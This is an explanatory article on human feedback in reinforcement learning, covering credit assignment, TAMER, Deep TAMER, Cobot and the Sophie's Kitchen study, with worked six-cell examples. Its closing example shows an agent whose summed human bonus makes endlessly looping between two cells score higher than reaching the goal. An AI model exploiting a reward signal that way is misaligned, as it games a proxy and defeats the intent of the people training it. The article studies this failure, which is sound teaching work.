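# Value shaping in reinforcement learning: how immediate human feedback helps when rewards are sparse or delayed

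## Delayed rewards and the problem of assigning credit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It suits tasks that require a series of decisions, such as playing a game or moving a robot arm, and AI developers now also use it to adjust language models after their initial training. In many of these tasks, the reward comes only at the end. A chess program that wins after sixty moves receives one reward for all sixty, and its learning algorithm has to determine, usually over many games, which moves contributed to the win. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem.

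Value shaping is one response to the credit assignment problem. A person watches the agent and judges its actions as they happen, with a button, a word or a gesture, and the algorithm treats each judgement as an estimate of how good that action is in the long run. The person therefore does part of the credit assignment, and can often foresee an action's consequences long before the agent reaches them. Researchers disagree about whether to interpret human judgements this way. Some treat them as rewards to add up over time like any others, and some as evaluations of the agent's current behaviour. Others think that, with enough practice, the agent can learn from outcomes alone.

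### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a; the environment then returns a reward R and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses, so that π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Learning means finding a policy that collects a lot of reward over the long run, and "the long run" has an exact meaning. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write the return from step t onward as

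Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

This is the sum of all rewards still to come, with each one reduced according to how long the agent must wait for it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, as 0.9 one step after that, and as about 0.35 ten steps after the next step. At γ = 0, every term but the first vanishes, so the learner is myopic and picks whatever has the best immediate signal.

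Since the future is uncertain, algorithms work with the expected return. There are two versions of it, one for states and one for actions:

V(s) = expected Gₜ, starting in state s and following π

Q(s, a) = expected Gₜ, starting in state s, taking action a, and following π afterwards

V, the state value, measures how good it is to be somewhere. Q, the action value, measures how good it is to do something there. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give Q in a form that shows what credit assignment has to achieve:

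Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An action can therefore have a high value even when its immediate reward is zero. The difficulty is that the learner observes only the immediate reward and must estimate the value of the next state.

The last quantity is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

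The advantage of an action measures how much better or worse it is than the policy's average in that state. A positive advantage means the agent should take the action more often than it does now. In any state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

V, Q and A all depend on the policy π. For example, a clever opening move is worth little to a player who will blunder right after it. "The value" of an action usually means its optimal value, which is its value if the agent acts as well as possible from then on.

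### A row of six cells

An agent starts in cell 1 of a row of six cells and moves one cell left or right at each step. If it tries to move left from cell 1, it stays there. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches cell 6, which ends the run, and a reward of 0 for every other step. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The best policy is to always go right. From cell 5 the reward comes on the next step, so V(5) = 1. Each additional step multiplies the value by 0.9, so V(4) = 0.9, V(3) = 0.81, V(2) = 0.729 and V(1) = 0.656. For an agent that moves left or right with equal probability, the value of cell 1 is only about 0.17, because on average it reaches the reward much later.

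How does an agent find these values if nobody tells it where the reward is? Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action and corrects one of them after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and the maximum is the best estimate available there. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new evidence. At α = 1 the old estimate drops out and the rule becomes "reward plus 0.9 times the best estimate for the next cell".

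Suppose all the estimates start at zero, α is 1, and the agent goes straight to the right on every run. On the first run, the steps out of cells 1 to 4 earn nothing and lead to cells whose estimates are still zero, so the estimates for those steps stay at zero. Only the final step changes an estimate, setting Q(5, right) to 1. On the second run, the step from cell 4 to cell 5 raises Q(4, right) to 0.9. Q(3, right) stays at zero until the third run because its update on the second run came before Q(4, right) changed. The reward's effect spreads back one cell per run, so the estimate for the start cell first changes on the fifth.

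| Cell | Optimal Q, right | Optimal Q, left | Advantage of left under the best policy | Successful run on which Q(right) first changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 1st |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 | 2nd |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.656 | −0.154 | 3rd |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.590 | −0.139 | 4th |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.590 | −0.066 | 5th |

The value moves back exactly one cell per run only if the agent takes the straight path. An agent that reaches cell 5, doubles back and comes through again can carry it back further in a single run. Tasks with random outcomes generally need a lower learning rate, which makes the estimates grow more slowly. With α = 0.5, the start cell still first changes on the fifth run, but its estimate rises only to 0.02, while the correct value is 0.656.

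Five runs are manageable, but on a task of a thousand steps the same rule needs a thousand successes before the reward affects the first decision. This is why practitioners rarely use the rule in its basic form, and why methods such as eligibility traces, which pass a reward back over many earlier steps at once, have been around for so long.

Passing the reward back all at once has its own drawback. REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, waits for the run to end and then makes every action in it more likely in proportion to the return that followed. The start cell now gets credit from the first success, but so does every other step in the run. If a run goes right, left, and then right five times, the move to the left only wastes two steps, yet the return that followed it is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The later move to the right from the same cell scores 0.73. Both numbers are positive,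 so the algorithm can find that left is the worse choice only by comparing them over enough runs to average out the luck, whereas a person watching could tell in about a second.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a task in which an agent must pick up a key and later reach a goal tile behind a door. While still exploring, the agent picks up the key, makes hundreds of irrelevant moves, and then reaches the goal by chance. Methods that assign credit by closeness in time give more credit to the last of those moves than to picking up the key. The survey notes that such methods usually do poorly on tasks with delayed effects. Closeness in time is not a reasonable guide early in learning, when the agent most needs one, though the survey notes that it may be once the policy is already optimal.

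The problem is older than these algorithms. The survey describes a "multitude of" decisions between the key and the door, a phrase borrowed from *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961). That paper listed learning as one of the field's five main problem areas, alongside search, pattern recognition, planning and induction. Richard Sutton then studied how to assign credit over time in his 1984 doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, written under Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Sutton and Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning.

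### Sparse, delayed, and merely late

A sparse reward is zero on almost every step, while a delayed reward arrives many steps after the actions that caused it. Writers often conflate the two, and the reward in the row of cells is both, but a reward can be one without the other. For example, if a lever in one room of a large building gives a reward as soon as the agent pulls it, the reward is sparse but has no delay. A daily wage for work done a month earlier is delayed but not sparse.

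Sparseness and delay also cause different problems. Sparseness makes it hard to find any reward to learn from. In the row of six cells, an agent that moves at random needs 30 moves on average to reach cell 6 for the first time, against five by the direct route. That is manageable, and even if the goal were twenty moves away, the average would be only 420. But if any move to the left sent the agent all the way back to cell 1, the average would rise to 62 for a goal five moves away and to more than two million for one twenty moves away. No method of assigning credit helps here, because there is no credit to assign until the agent first reaches the goal. Delay causes problems later, when a reward has arrived and the algorithm must determine what caused it.

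A person's immediate judgement can help with both. It comes before the agent has had any success, and it attaches to one action.

In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) distinguishes a further defect, the coarse reward, which evaluates a whole sequence of decisions without showing which ones were good. He illustrates sparse rewards with a robot arm that registers success only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in place. His example of an imperfect proxy for what people want is a learned model that gives an entire language model response a single score, and that score is also coarse.

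Human reaction time causes a separate kind of delay that has little to do with delayed rewards. If an agent moves several times a second and a person presses a button to approve the step from cell 2 to cell 3, the agent may be in cell 5 when the press registers, and a naive program will credit the wrong step. The problem here is to identify which action the person had in mind, whereas with a late outcome it is to identify which action made the difference, which no one may know. Reaction time is also short and fairly predictable, so the remedy is simple. Najar and Chetouani report that in 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone spread each human signal backward over the actions in a fixed window of time. Such a window doesn't help with an outcome hundreds of steps away, and an algorithm can include it while still treating every judgement as a comment on the present moment.

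### Where a person's advice can enter

Najar and Chetouani divide the advice people give an agent during a task into guidance, which concerns the next action, and feedback, which concerns the last one. Feedback may be corrective, naming the action the agent should have taken, or evaluative, judging the action it took. Evaluative feedback can be a number between −1 and 1, a plain plus or minus, a word of praise, or a label such as "correct". It takes little effort to give and is usually easier to build into a system than a proper reward function, but it carries little information. In the row of cells, a minus for going left is equivalent to an instruction to go right, but in a task with fifty possible actions it rules out only one. The agent must still experiment, although it can stop once the person approves an action.

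The survey's main contribution is to show where such a signal can enter a learning system. A typical system turns rewards into value estimates, value estimates into a policy, and the policy into a decision, and a person's input can enter at any of those points. Suppose somebody watching the row of cells gives +1 when the agent goes right in cell 3.

Reward shaping adds the person's +1 to the task reward, giving R′ = R + Rʰ, where Rʰ is the human feedback. The algorithm treats the sum like any other reward. The step in cell 3 now has a reward of 1, and over later runs Q-learning passes a discounted share of it back to cells 2 and 1. Feedback on one move therefore changes the estimates for other moves, which is sometimes useful. Whether it also changes which policy is best depends on how the designer constructs the added term.

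Value shaping treats the person's +1 as direct information about the action value Q(3, right) and does not pass it back to cells 1 and 2. Najar and Chetouani trace the idea to Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, who in 1994 trained a learner with its discount factor set to zero. With the task reward alone, such a myopic learner has no basis for choosing an action in cells 1 to 4, because every action there gives a reward of 0. If a person approves each move to the right and disapproves each move to the left, the learner needs at most one judgement of each action in each cell, ten in all, to act perfectly, even if it has never reached cell 6. Its success then depends on the person correctly judging which actions are best in the long run.

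Policy shaping uses feedback to change the agent's action probabilities without changing any estimates of return. In cell 3, the +1 makes "right" more probable. One version uses the REINFORCE update with the person's number in place of the return. Another infers a policy from the person's approvals and disapprovals, then multiplies its probabilities by those of the policy the agent has learned from rewards.

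In decision biasing, the fourth strategy, a person limits the agent's current choice of action, for instance to "right" only, without changing anything the agent has stored. The agent then learns from whatever happens next. Researchers have used this strategy mostly with guidance and instructions, since a judgement that comes after an action is too late to steer it.

Each of these strategies can either use the teacher's feedback directly or model the teacher. In the first case, each judgement changes the learner as it arrives. In the second, the system trains a model to predict what the person would say about any state and action, and uses those predictions. If the model generalises well, it can supply feedback for steps that nobody judged. Najar and Chetouani call these two approaches model-free and model-based shaping, which can be confusing because in most of reinforcement learning, including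 Poole and Lee's usage, a model-based method is one that models the environment.

The same formula can serve as value shaping or policy shaping. If H(s, a) is the predicted human judgement and β is a weight, a system can add βH to its action values, giving Q(s, a) + βH(s, a). The survey classifies this as value shaping if the sum changes the Q-function, and as policy shaping if the system uses the sum only to pick its next action and leaves Q unchanged.

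Researchers use the word "shaping" differently. Najar and Chetouani use it for every way of working advice into learning, while much of the literature reserves it for extra rewards. This disagreement causes the most confusion over TAMER, a system Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. TAMER learns to predict a person's judgements and takes the action it predicts the person will rate highest. Knox and Stone called this interactive shaping. Najar and Chetouani first discuss it under reward shaping, because it converts feedback into rewards and models them. Under value shaping, they then note that a discount factor of zero makes those rewards equivalent to action values.

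Bahrpeyma (August 2026) classifies methods by what happens to the task reward. He reserves "reward shaping" for methods that keep the task reward and add something to it. He classes TAMER as reward replacement because its agent maximises predicted human approval without including the task reward. He puts methods that act on the policy and leave the reward unchanged in another class, "reward-adjacent guidance". He states that these classes are his own and not standard usage.

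The survey classifies methods by where a signal enters the learner, while the newer framework classifies them by what happens to the task reward. These classifications mostly don't conflict, because a method can replace the reward and shape values at the same time. The formula for Q also explains the survey's double entry. At γ = 0 the second term disappears and Q(s, a) = R(s, a), so reward and action value are the same for a myopic learner. The two readings predict different behaviour only when γ is above zero.

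The label matters in practice because calling TAMER reward shaping might lead readers to assume a guarantee it lacks. A well-known theorem shows that potential-based reward shaping, which adds an extra reward of a particular mathematical form, leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. Bahrpeyma restricts that guarantee to methods that add to a task reward.

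## The view that a human signal states an action's value

TAMER learns from human approval alone and has no task reward to correct it, so it depends on the person judging an action's long-term effects correctly. One reason to rely on the person is that people can foresee some of these effects. In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car starts in a valley and must reach the top of the hill on its right. It has to build momentum by going back and forth between the two slopes, so driving up the left slope is often the correct move even though it takes the car away from the goal. A learning algorithm may need many attempts to discover this, but a person who understands the problem can approve the move while the car is making it.

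Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer removes the credit assignment problem by considering an action's long-term effects before pressing a key. The key press is then a direct label on the action, so the learner only has to predict how the trainer would judge each available action and take the one with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone consider it unnecessary to add up expected future judgements instead, because the judgements already determine what to do.

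They also point out that judging a behavior takes less skill than demonstrating it. For example, many people who can't fly a helicopter can tell when one is flying badly.

### Robot shaping

In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) trained simulated and real robots. The robots learned through classifier systems, which are collections of condition–action rules, combined with a genetic algorithm that generates new rules from successful ones. Most of the experiments involved simple reactive behaviour, in which a robot responds to what it currently senses. In the hierarchical designs, the robot also had to learn to coordinate its basic responses. Dorigo and Colombetti got the best results when both the robot's architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour they wanted.

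Dorigo's *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse* describes a small real robot that learned to approach a light source under various noise and lesion conditions. Dorigo used training to reduce the number of learning cycles the robot needed. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) later described the trainer's job as judging how useful an action is "as stage setting" for the goal. Driving up the left slope in mountain car is useful in this way.

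As Najar and Chetouani explain, the 1994 learner could use a discount factor of zero because each evaluation was an immediate response to an action. Those evaluations may not have come from a person, though. In *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a later paper by Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues, including Dorigo and Colombetti, a computer program evaluated the robot. This work is therefore stronger evidence that a myopic learner can master a task from good immediate evaluations than that people can provide such evaluations.

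### From reinforcement learning to supervised learning

Q-learning moves each estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose the person's signal h replaces r, γ is 0, and Ĥ is the name of the learned function. The rule becomes:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

In the new rule, the target is h, which comes from outside the learner and doesn't depend on any of its estimates. In ordinary Q-learning, the target includes the learner's estimate for the next state, s′, which is wrong at first and keeps changing, so the reward's effect spreads back slowly through the row of cells.

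Each judgement is now a training example. The input is a state and an action, the correct output is h, and the rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½[h − Ĥ(s, a)]². Fitting a function to labelled examples is called supervised learning, which engineers also use to train programs to recognise objects in photographs. If a person repeatedly judges the same action, giving +1 two-thirds of the time and −1 otherwise, the learner's estimate settles near the average, 1/3, provided the learning rate is small.

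On the supplementary site for their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone list the changes that turn Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning, into TAMER. The programmer sets γ to 0, replaces the reward with the human signal, makes the agent always choose the action with the highest prediction, and skips the update when the person gives no signal. The programmer also removes the eligibility traces, since there is no late reward to pass back. Knox and Stone also suggest considering a smaller learning rate.

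Learning from these judgements still differs from ordinary supervised learning, where each example comes with its correct label. A judgement scores only the action the agent took, so the agent's choices determine which examples it sees, and it has to try different actions to learn their values. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, the one-step form of reinforcement learning.

### The condition for success

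The agent takes the action with the highest prediction, so it acts optimally if the following holds in every state it reaches:

the action a that maximises Ĥ(s, a) is an optimal action in s

Knox and Stone say that Ĥ should rank all the actions in a state in the same order as the person would, but a greedy agent only needs the best action to be ranked first. Suppose three actions have optimal values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the learner predicts 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2. Every prediction is wrong, and the last two actions are in the wrong order, but the agent still picks the best action. A regression model can rank actions correctly long before it predicts their values accurately, which helps explain why TAMER can learn from so little data.

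The condition can fail because the person misjudges which action is best. It can also fail when the person judges correctly but the agent never receives the relevant feedback. Suppose all predictions start at 0 and the first action the agent tries gets +0.2. That action now ranks above everything untried, so a greedy agent repeats it and may never try an action the person would have rated +1. To avoid this, the person has to give mediocre actions negative feedback, not just weaker approval.

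### One signal per cell

In the row of six cells, suppose all predictions start at 0, α is 1, and the person judges only the agent's first move in each cell. If the agent moves right, the person gives +1, which raises the prediction for right to 1 and leaves left at 0. If it moves left, the person gives −1, which lowers the prediction for left to −1 and leaves right at 0. So one correct signal is enough to rank right above left in a cell, and five signals are enough for the whole task. Any positive learning rate gives the same result because only the ranking of the predictions matters.

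At worst, the agent tries left first in every cell and takes 14 moves to finish its first run. Every later run takes five. An agent that moves at random takes 30 moves on average to reach cell 6.

Five signals are enough only because each cell offers two actions. In a state with fifty actions, only one of which is good, an agent might receive 49 disapprovals before it tries the right one.

A single uncorrected mistake is also enough to keep the agent from the goal. If the person accidentally approves moving left in cell 3, the agent moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 until someone corrects it. A person who is still watching will notice, and at this learning rate one disapproval of that move fixes it.

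### TAMER, module by module

Knox and Stone (2008) introduced the TAMER framework (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) divides it into modules for credit assignment, supervised learning and action selection. The credit assignment module deals only with human reaction time.

If an agent acts less than about once a second, the program can ask people to judge the last action before the next one finishes. Mountain car is too fast for that, with an action about every 150 milliseconds. TAMER therefore assumes a probability density f for the delay between an action and the response to it. The credit for each recent time step is the probability that it was the one the person meant:

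credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from the end of the step to its start, with x measured in seconds before the press

For mountain car, Knox and Stone used a uniform density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The lower limit reflects studies suggesting that people can't react faster than that. The density is 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second, across the window and zero elsewhere.

Suppose a trainer approves of the car's switch from accelerating left to accelerating right. The approval, h = +1, registers just as a later step ends.

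| Seconds before the press | Action | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | Right | 0 s | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | Right | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | Right (the switch) | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | Left | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1. A program that gave all the credit to the latest action would have given the switch none. TAMER gives the switch 0.375, but it gives the same credit to the push to the left just before the switch.

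The supervised learning module then compares the signal with the credit-weighted sum of its predictions for these steps. If all the predictions are 0, the sum is 0 and the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a separate weight for each state and action, the predictions for the switch and the push to the left each rise by 0.1 × 1 × 0.375, or 0.0375. The prediction for the step after the switch rises by 0.025.

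Repeated feedback helps to separate the switch from the pushes around it. Suppose the trainer approves the same switch twice more, once reacting a step sooner and once a step later. Over the three presses, the switch receives 1.0 in total credit, the left push before it 0.75 and the right push after it 0.625. These differences are modest, so the method also relies on the trainer disapproving of left pushes that come at the wrong time. Knox and Stone accept that their assumption of a single target for each press will sometimes be wrong, but they expect the effect to be small because several steps share the credit.

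TAMER can use any regression method that updates as data arrives and generalises to new states. The 2009 versions used linear models, which multiply each feature of a situation by a learned weight and add the results. In Tetris, the features described how placing a piece changed the board, so disapproval of one placement could lower the predictions for similar placements elsewhere. The program does not update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may just have stopped paying attention.

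Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so an action praised early on might get no praise later. They had not tested this, but it is one reason they wanted a model that could keep changing.

The agent takes the action with the highest prediction. It makes no random moves to explore, which is unusual in reinforcement learning. The trainer drives exploration by disapproving of an unwanted action until another action has a higher prediction, and the agent then tries that one. Knox and Stone note that this is not enough if there is a good action the trainer doesn't know about.

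### Tetris and mountain car, 2009

Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine trainers on Tetris and nineteen on mountain car. For each task, at least a quarter of the trainers couldn't program, and none learned how the agent's algorithm worked. The trainers pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. In Tetris, they judged each piece's placement while the next piece was falling and could press a key repeatedly for emphasis. They also received some advice on strategy and competed for a prize.

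The Tetris trainers practised on two runs, and the study reports the third, for which each trainer started with a fresh agent. By its third game, the average agent was clearing about 66 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for other methods:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
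| RRL-KBR (relational reinforcement learning) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than any of the other algorithms, but three of them eventually played far better. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. The trainers' judgement, the linear model, or both may have limited the agent, and the study can't separate their effects. The count of three games excludes the practice runs, in which the trainers were learning to train.

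In Tetris, burying a gap under a badly placed piece brings no immediate penalty but makes lines harder to clear later. A human trainer can foresee this and disapprove as soon as the piece lands, whereas an agent that learns from cleared lines has to connect the later difficulty to the earlier placement.

The mountain car study was a closer comparison, because Knox and Stone ran the competing algorithm, Sarsa(λ), themselves. Each trainer trained three agents for twenty episodes each, and the results cover each trainer's second and third agents. Sarsa(λ) used the same features and received a reward of −1 for every time step until the car reached the goal. This reward is identical for every action, so although it isn't sparse, it measures only how long the whole attempt took. Knox and Stone tuned one version to do well over three episodes and another to do well over twenty.

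On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the version tuned for three episodes. They also beat the version tuned for twenty during the first five episodes, after which the two were comparable. Agents from the five best trainers outperformed both versions throughout, while agents from the five worst did somewhat worse than the twenty-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the fifteen who had one.

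Knox and Stone describe these results as less dramatic than those for Tetris, but the results are arguably more informative. The AI students were instructed to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of a near-optimal strategy, so these trainers had the foresight that value shaping requires. Even so, the advantage over a well-tuned algorithm was mostly early and depended on the trainer.

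### Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling

Both of these tasks gave the agent a compact description of its situation. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017; conference version April 2018) tested whether the approach could work from screen images, using the Atari game Bowling. The player positions a character, releases a ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The deep reinforcement learning systems of the time did badly at this game, with several scoring between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 even after days of training. The researchers thought this was probably due to the sparse reward.

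Deep TAMER replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network whose input was the two latest game screens, or 51,200 numbers. Before any person gave feedback, an autoencoder network learned from screens of random play to compress each input to 100 numbers and reconstruct the input from them. During training with a person, the system only had to learn a small network that turned those 100 numbers into a predicted judgement for each of the game's four actions.

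Warnell and colleagues also changed the way the system used each signal. In 2009, the error came from comparing the signal with a weighted sum of predictions. Deep TAMER compares the signal with the prediction for each recent action separately, and minimises

w × [ Ĥ(s, a) − h ]²

where w is the probability that the person meant that action. The window ran from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the signal. At roughly twenty steps a second, it covers about 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013. The system stored all the feedback, usually around a thousand signals per session, and kept relearning from it between key presses.

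Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents, and five trained agents with the original TAMER on the same screens. Each person played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for fifteen. The average Deep TAMER agent passed the trainers' own average score after seven minutes, and after fifteen it passed the score of a professional games tester from an earlier study. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Neither the original TAMER nor two leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned anything useful in the same time.

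These results support the claim that people can judge better than they can perform. But they fit poorly with the Tetris results, where trainers reached the limit of what they could teach long before the agents played well by machine standards.

The Bowling results have several limitations. Two games give only a rough measure of how well a person plays, and the fifteen minutes exclude the time spent training the autoencoder. Warnell and colleagues attribute the original TAMER's failure to its linear model, but Deep TAMER also used a different error measure and reused old feedback, and the experiment didn't test these changes separately. The four-second window also let trainers watch the ball roll for a while before judging the throw, so some of the feedback may have reflected what they had just seen rather than what they foresaw.

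### A robot that learned from gestures

TAMER trains a model of the person, but value shaping can also work without one, as in a robot that Anis Najar and colleagues built in 2016. Najar and Chetouani report that each piece of evaluative feedback directly updated the robot's action values, with a discount factor of zero.

The person could also instruct the robot with gestures, whose meanings were not programmed in. The robot learned them from the feedback, using Q-learning. If a person points left, the robot moves left and the person approves, the approval is evidence about the gesture as well as the move. The robot built a model that predicted action values from the gestures, and used those predictions to update its own values. This helps with a weakness of evaluative feedback, which can only come after the robot has acted. Once the robot has learned what a gesture means, it can use the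 gesture to identify a good action before trying any.

### When the best route changes

The main drawback of value shaping is that Ĥ records which action the person preferred in each state, but not what the person was trying to achieve. Ĥ therefore amounts to a policy, which can become wrong when the world changes, even if the goal stays the same.

Suppose somebody adds a door to the row of cells, so that moving left from cell 1 now leads to cell 6. The goal is now one step from cell 1 instead of five. From cell 2, it is two steps away going left and four going right. The trained agent still goes right from both cells because its predictions still rank right above left.

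An agent that had stored the goal and knew about the door could work out the new route without further help. With a reward of 1 for reaching cell 6 and γ at 0.9, it would calculate values of 1 for left and 0.81 for right in cell 1, and 0.9 for left and 0.729 for right in cell 2. The agent trained by value shaping can't do this calculation even if it knows about the door, because it hasn't stored cell 6 as the goal. Generalising from other states doesn't help either, since cell 1 looks the same as before and only the consequence of moving left has changed.

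A Q-learning agent would also start with outdated values, but it still receives the task reward, which will correct them if the agent ever tries left from cell 1. An agent that learns only from human feedback depends on the trainer for this correction. The trainer needs to judge only two cells again, but without those new judgements the agent keeps taking the long way round. A wall between cells 4 and 5 would be worse, since without new feedback the agent would push against it forever and never reach the open door at the other end.

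Knox and Stone recognised this limitation in their 2014 article. They reported that learners with a discount factor above zero gain a higher-level understanding of the task, because human rewards can then convey a goal as well as a policy. But the learner must then add up the rewards over time, and the sum can favour behaviour the trainer never wanted.

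## The view that a human signal is a reward to be added up

Suppose a person watching the row of six cells stays silent until the agent reaches cell 6, and then gives +1. A myopic learner learns only the last move from this, while a learner that adds up discounted rewards can also learn the earlier moves. If somebody later adds the door from cell 1 to cell 6, the second learner will switch to the new route after an exploratory move takes it through the door. The person doesn't need to know about the door and only has to keep giving +1 when the agent reaches cell 6.

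A summed signal can express a goal, and the agent may reach that goal by a route its teacher never thought of. Summing is also convenient because every standard algorithm accepts a reward, so a programmer can feed in the teacher's key presses and change nothing else. If the task has its own reward, the program can add the teacher's signal to it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes this sum as arguably the most common version of reward shaping, and notes that some systems drop the task reward and use the human signal alone.

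The drawback is that the credit assignment problem returns, because with one approval per success, the estimate for cell 1 doesn't change until the fifth run. Summing also assumes that a person's feedback works like a reward function, with the same behaviour earning the same total each time. Researchers could check this assumption in two early systems.

### Cobot

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community founded in 1990. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe letting it act on its own initiative and learn from whoever was in the room. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, start a word game called a roll call in one of two ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two people to each other.

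Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. Cobot also counted some of the community's ordinary verbs, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker signals. An earlier paper, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000), reports that many users had been applying such verbs to Cobot long before it could learn from them. Cobot credited each signal to its latest action and passed it back to earlier states and actions, as it would any other reward. It kept separate estimates for each user and combined the policies of everyone present, partly so that one enthusiastic user couldn't dominate.

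Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, or about one for every twenty actions. Most people gave too little feedback to teach it anything, and 218 of the 254 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. The most dedicated trainer, User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls. Cobot's learned policy for User M chose them with a probability of 0.99. User S gave feedback only 69 times, which raised the probability of a social comment to 0.38, compared with 0.11 if all nine actions were equally likely.

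The average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues instead attribute the fall to people growing bored with things they had enjoyed at first, and to satisfied users no longer giving feedback. Users M and S gave feedback less often as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned what they wanted. An algorithm that adds up rewards counts silence as zero, whether the user is satisfied or indifferent.

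Cobot shows that a standard algorithm can learn from human signals, but it is weak evidence for summing them. For most users, including User M, the learned preferences hardly depended on the situation. A learner that considered only immediate feedback would probably have found the same preference for roll calls in User M, so crediting feedback to earlier actions may have contributed little.

### A cake in a simulated kitchen

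Baking a cake depends much more on doing things in the right order. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach it to Sophie, a simulated robot. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, mix them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The simulation had about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Sophie learned by ordinary Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75, and lost a point for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven.

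The participants used a mouse to send any number from −1 to 1 at any time. They could also click on an object to attach the number to it, but the algorithm did not use the object. They trained Sophie for as long as they wanted and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could then do alone.

Seventeen of the 18 teachers succeeded, so untrained people can teach a learner that adds up their feedback to complete a task with many steps. But the numbers they gave differed from those of a reward function in three ways.

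First, many participants rewarded actions that hadn't happened yet. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but fifteen participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, which could only be a request to use it. Q-learning credits such a reward to whatever Sophie has just done.

Second, on average 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. Most people gave more positive rewards than negative ones even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on negative messages because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

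Third, the amount of feedback rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall. In interviews, participants said they gave more once they realised it was working. The opposite happened with Cobot, perhaps because participants in this study had a fixed task, a single session and a payment that depended on the result. In both cases, the total reward for a given behaviour depended on when it happened.

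The researchers responded by redesigning the learner. According to Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, Sophie's Kitchen also let users point to an object, and the agent then took actions that led it there. Users therefore no longer had to use rewards to make requests. MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie’s Kitchen*, reports that an agent designed around such habits learned more quickly and effectively. It also recommends that a learner make its intentions visible, for example through its gaze.

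### How a bonus changes the task

Even consistent feedback can keep an agent from its goal when an algorithm adds it up as reward. Suppose the person gives +1 every time the agent goes right from cell 3, and gives no other feedback. The task still gives a reward of 1 for reaching cell 6. From cell 3, the direct route earns the bonus at once and the task reward two steps later, for a return of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26. The best policy under the new reward therefore never reaches cell 6, even though the person meant to guide the agent there.

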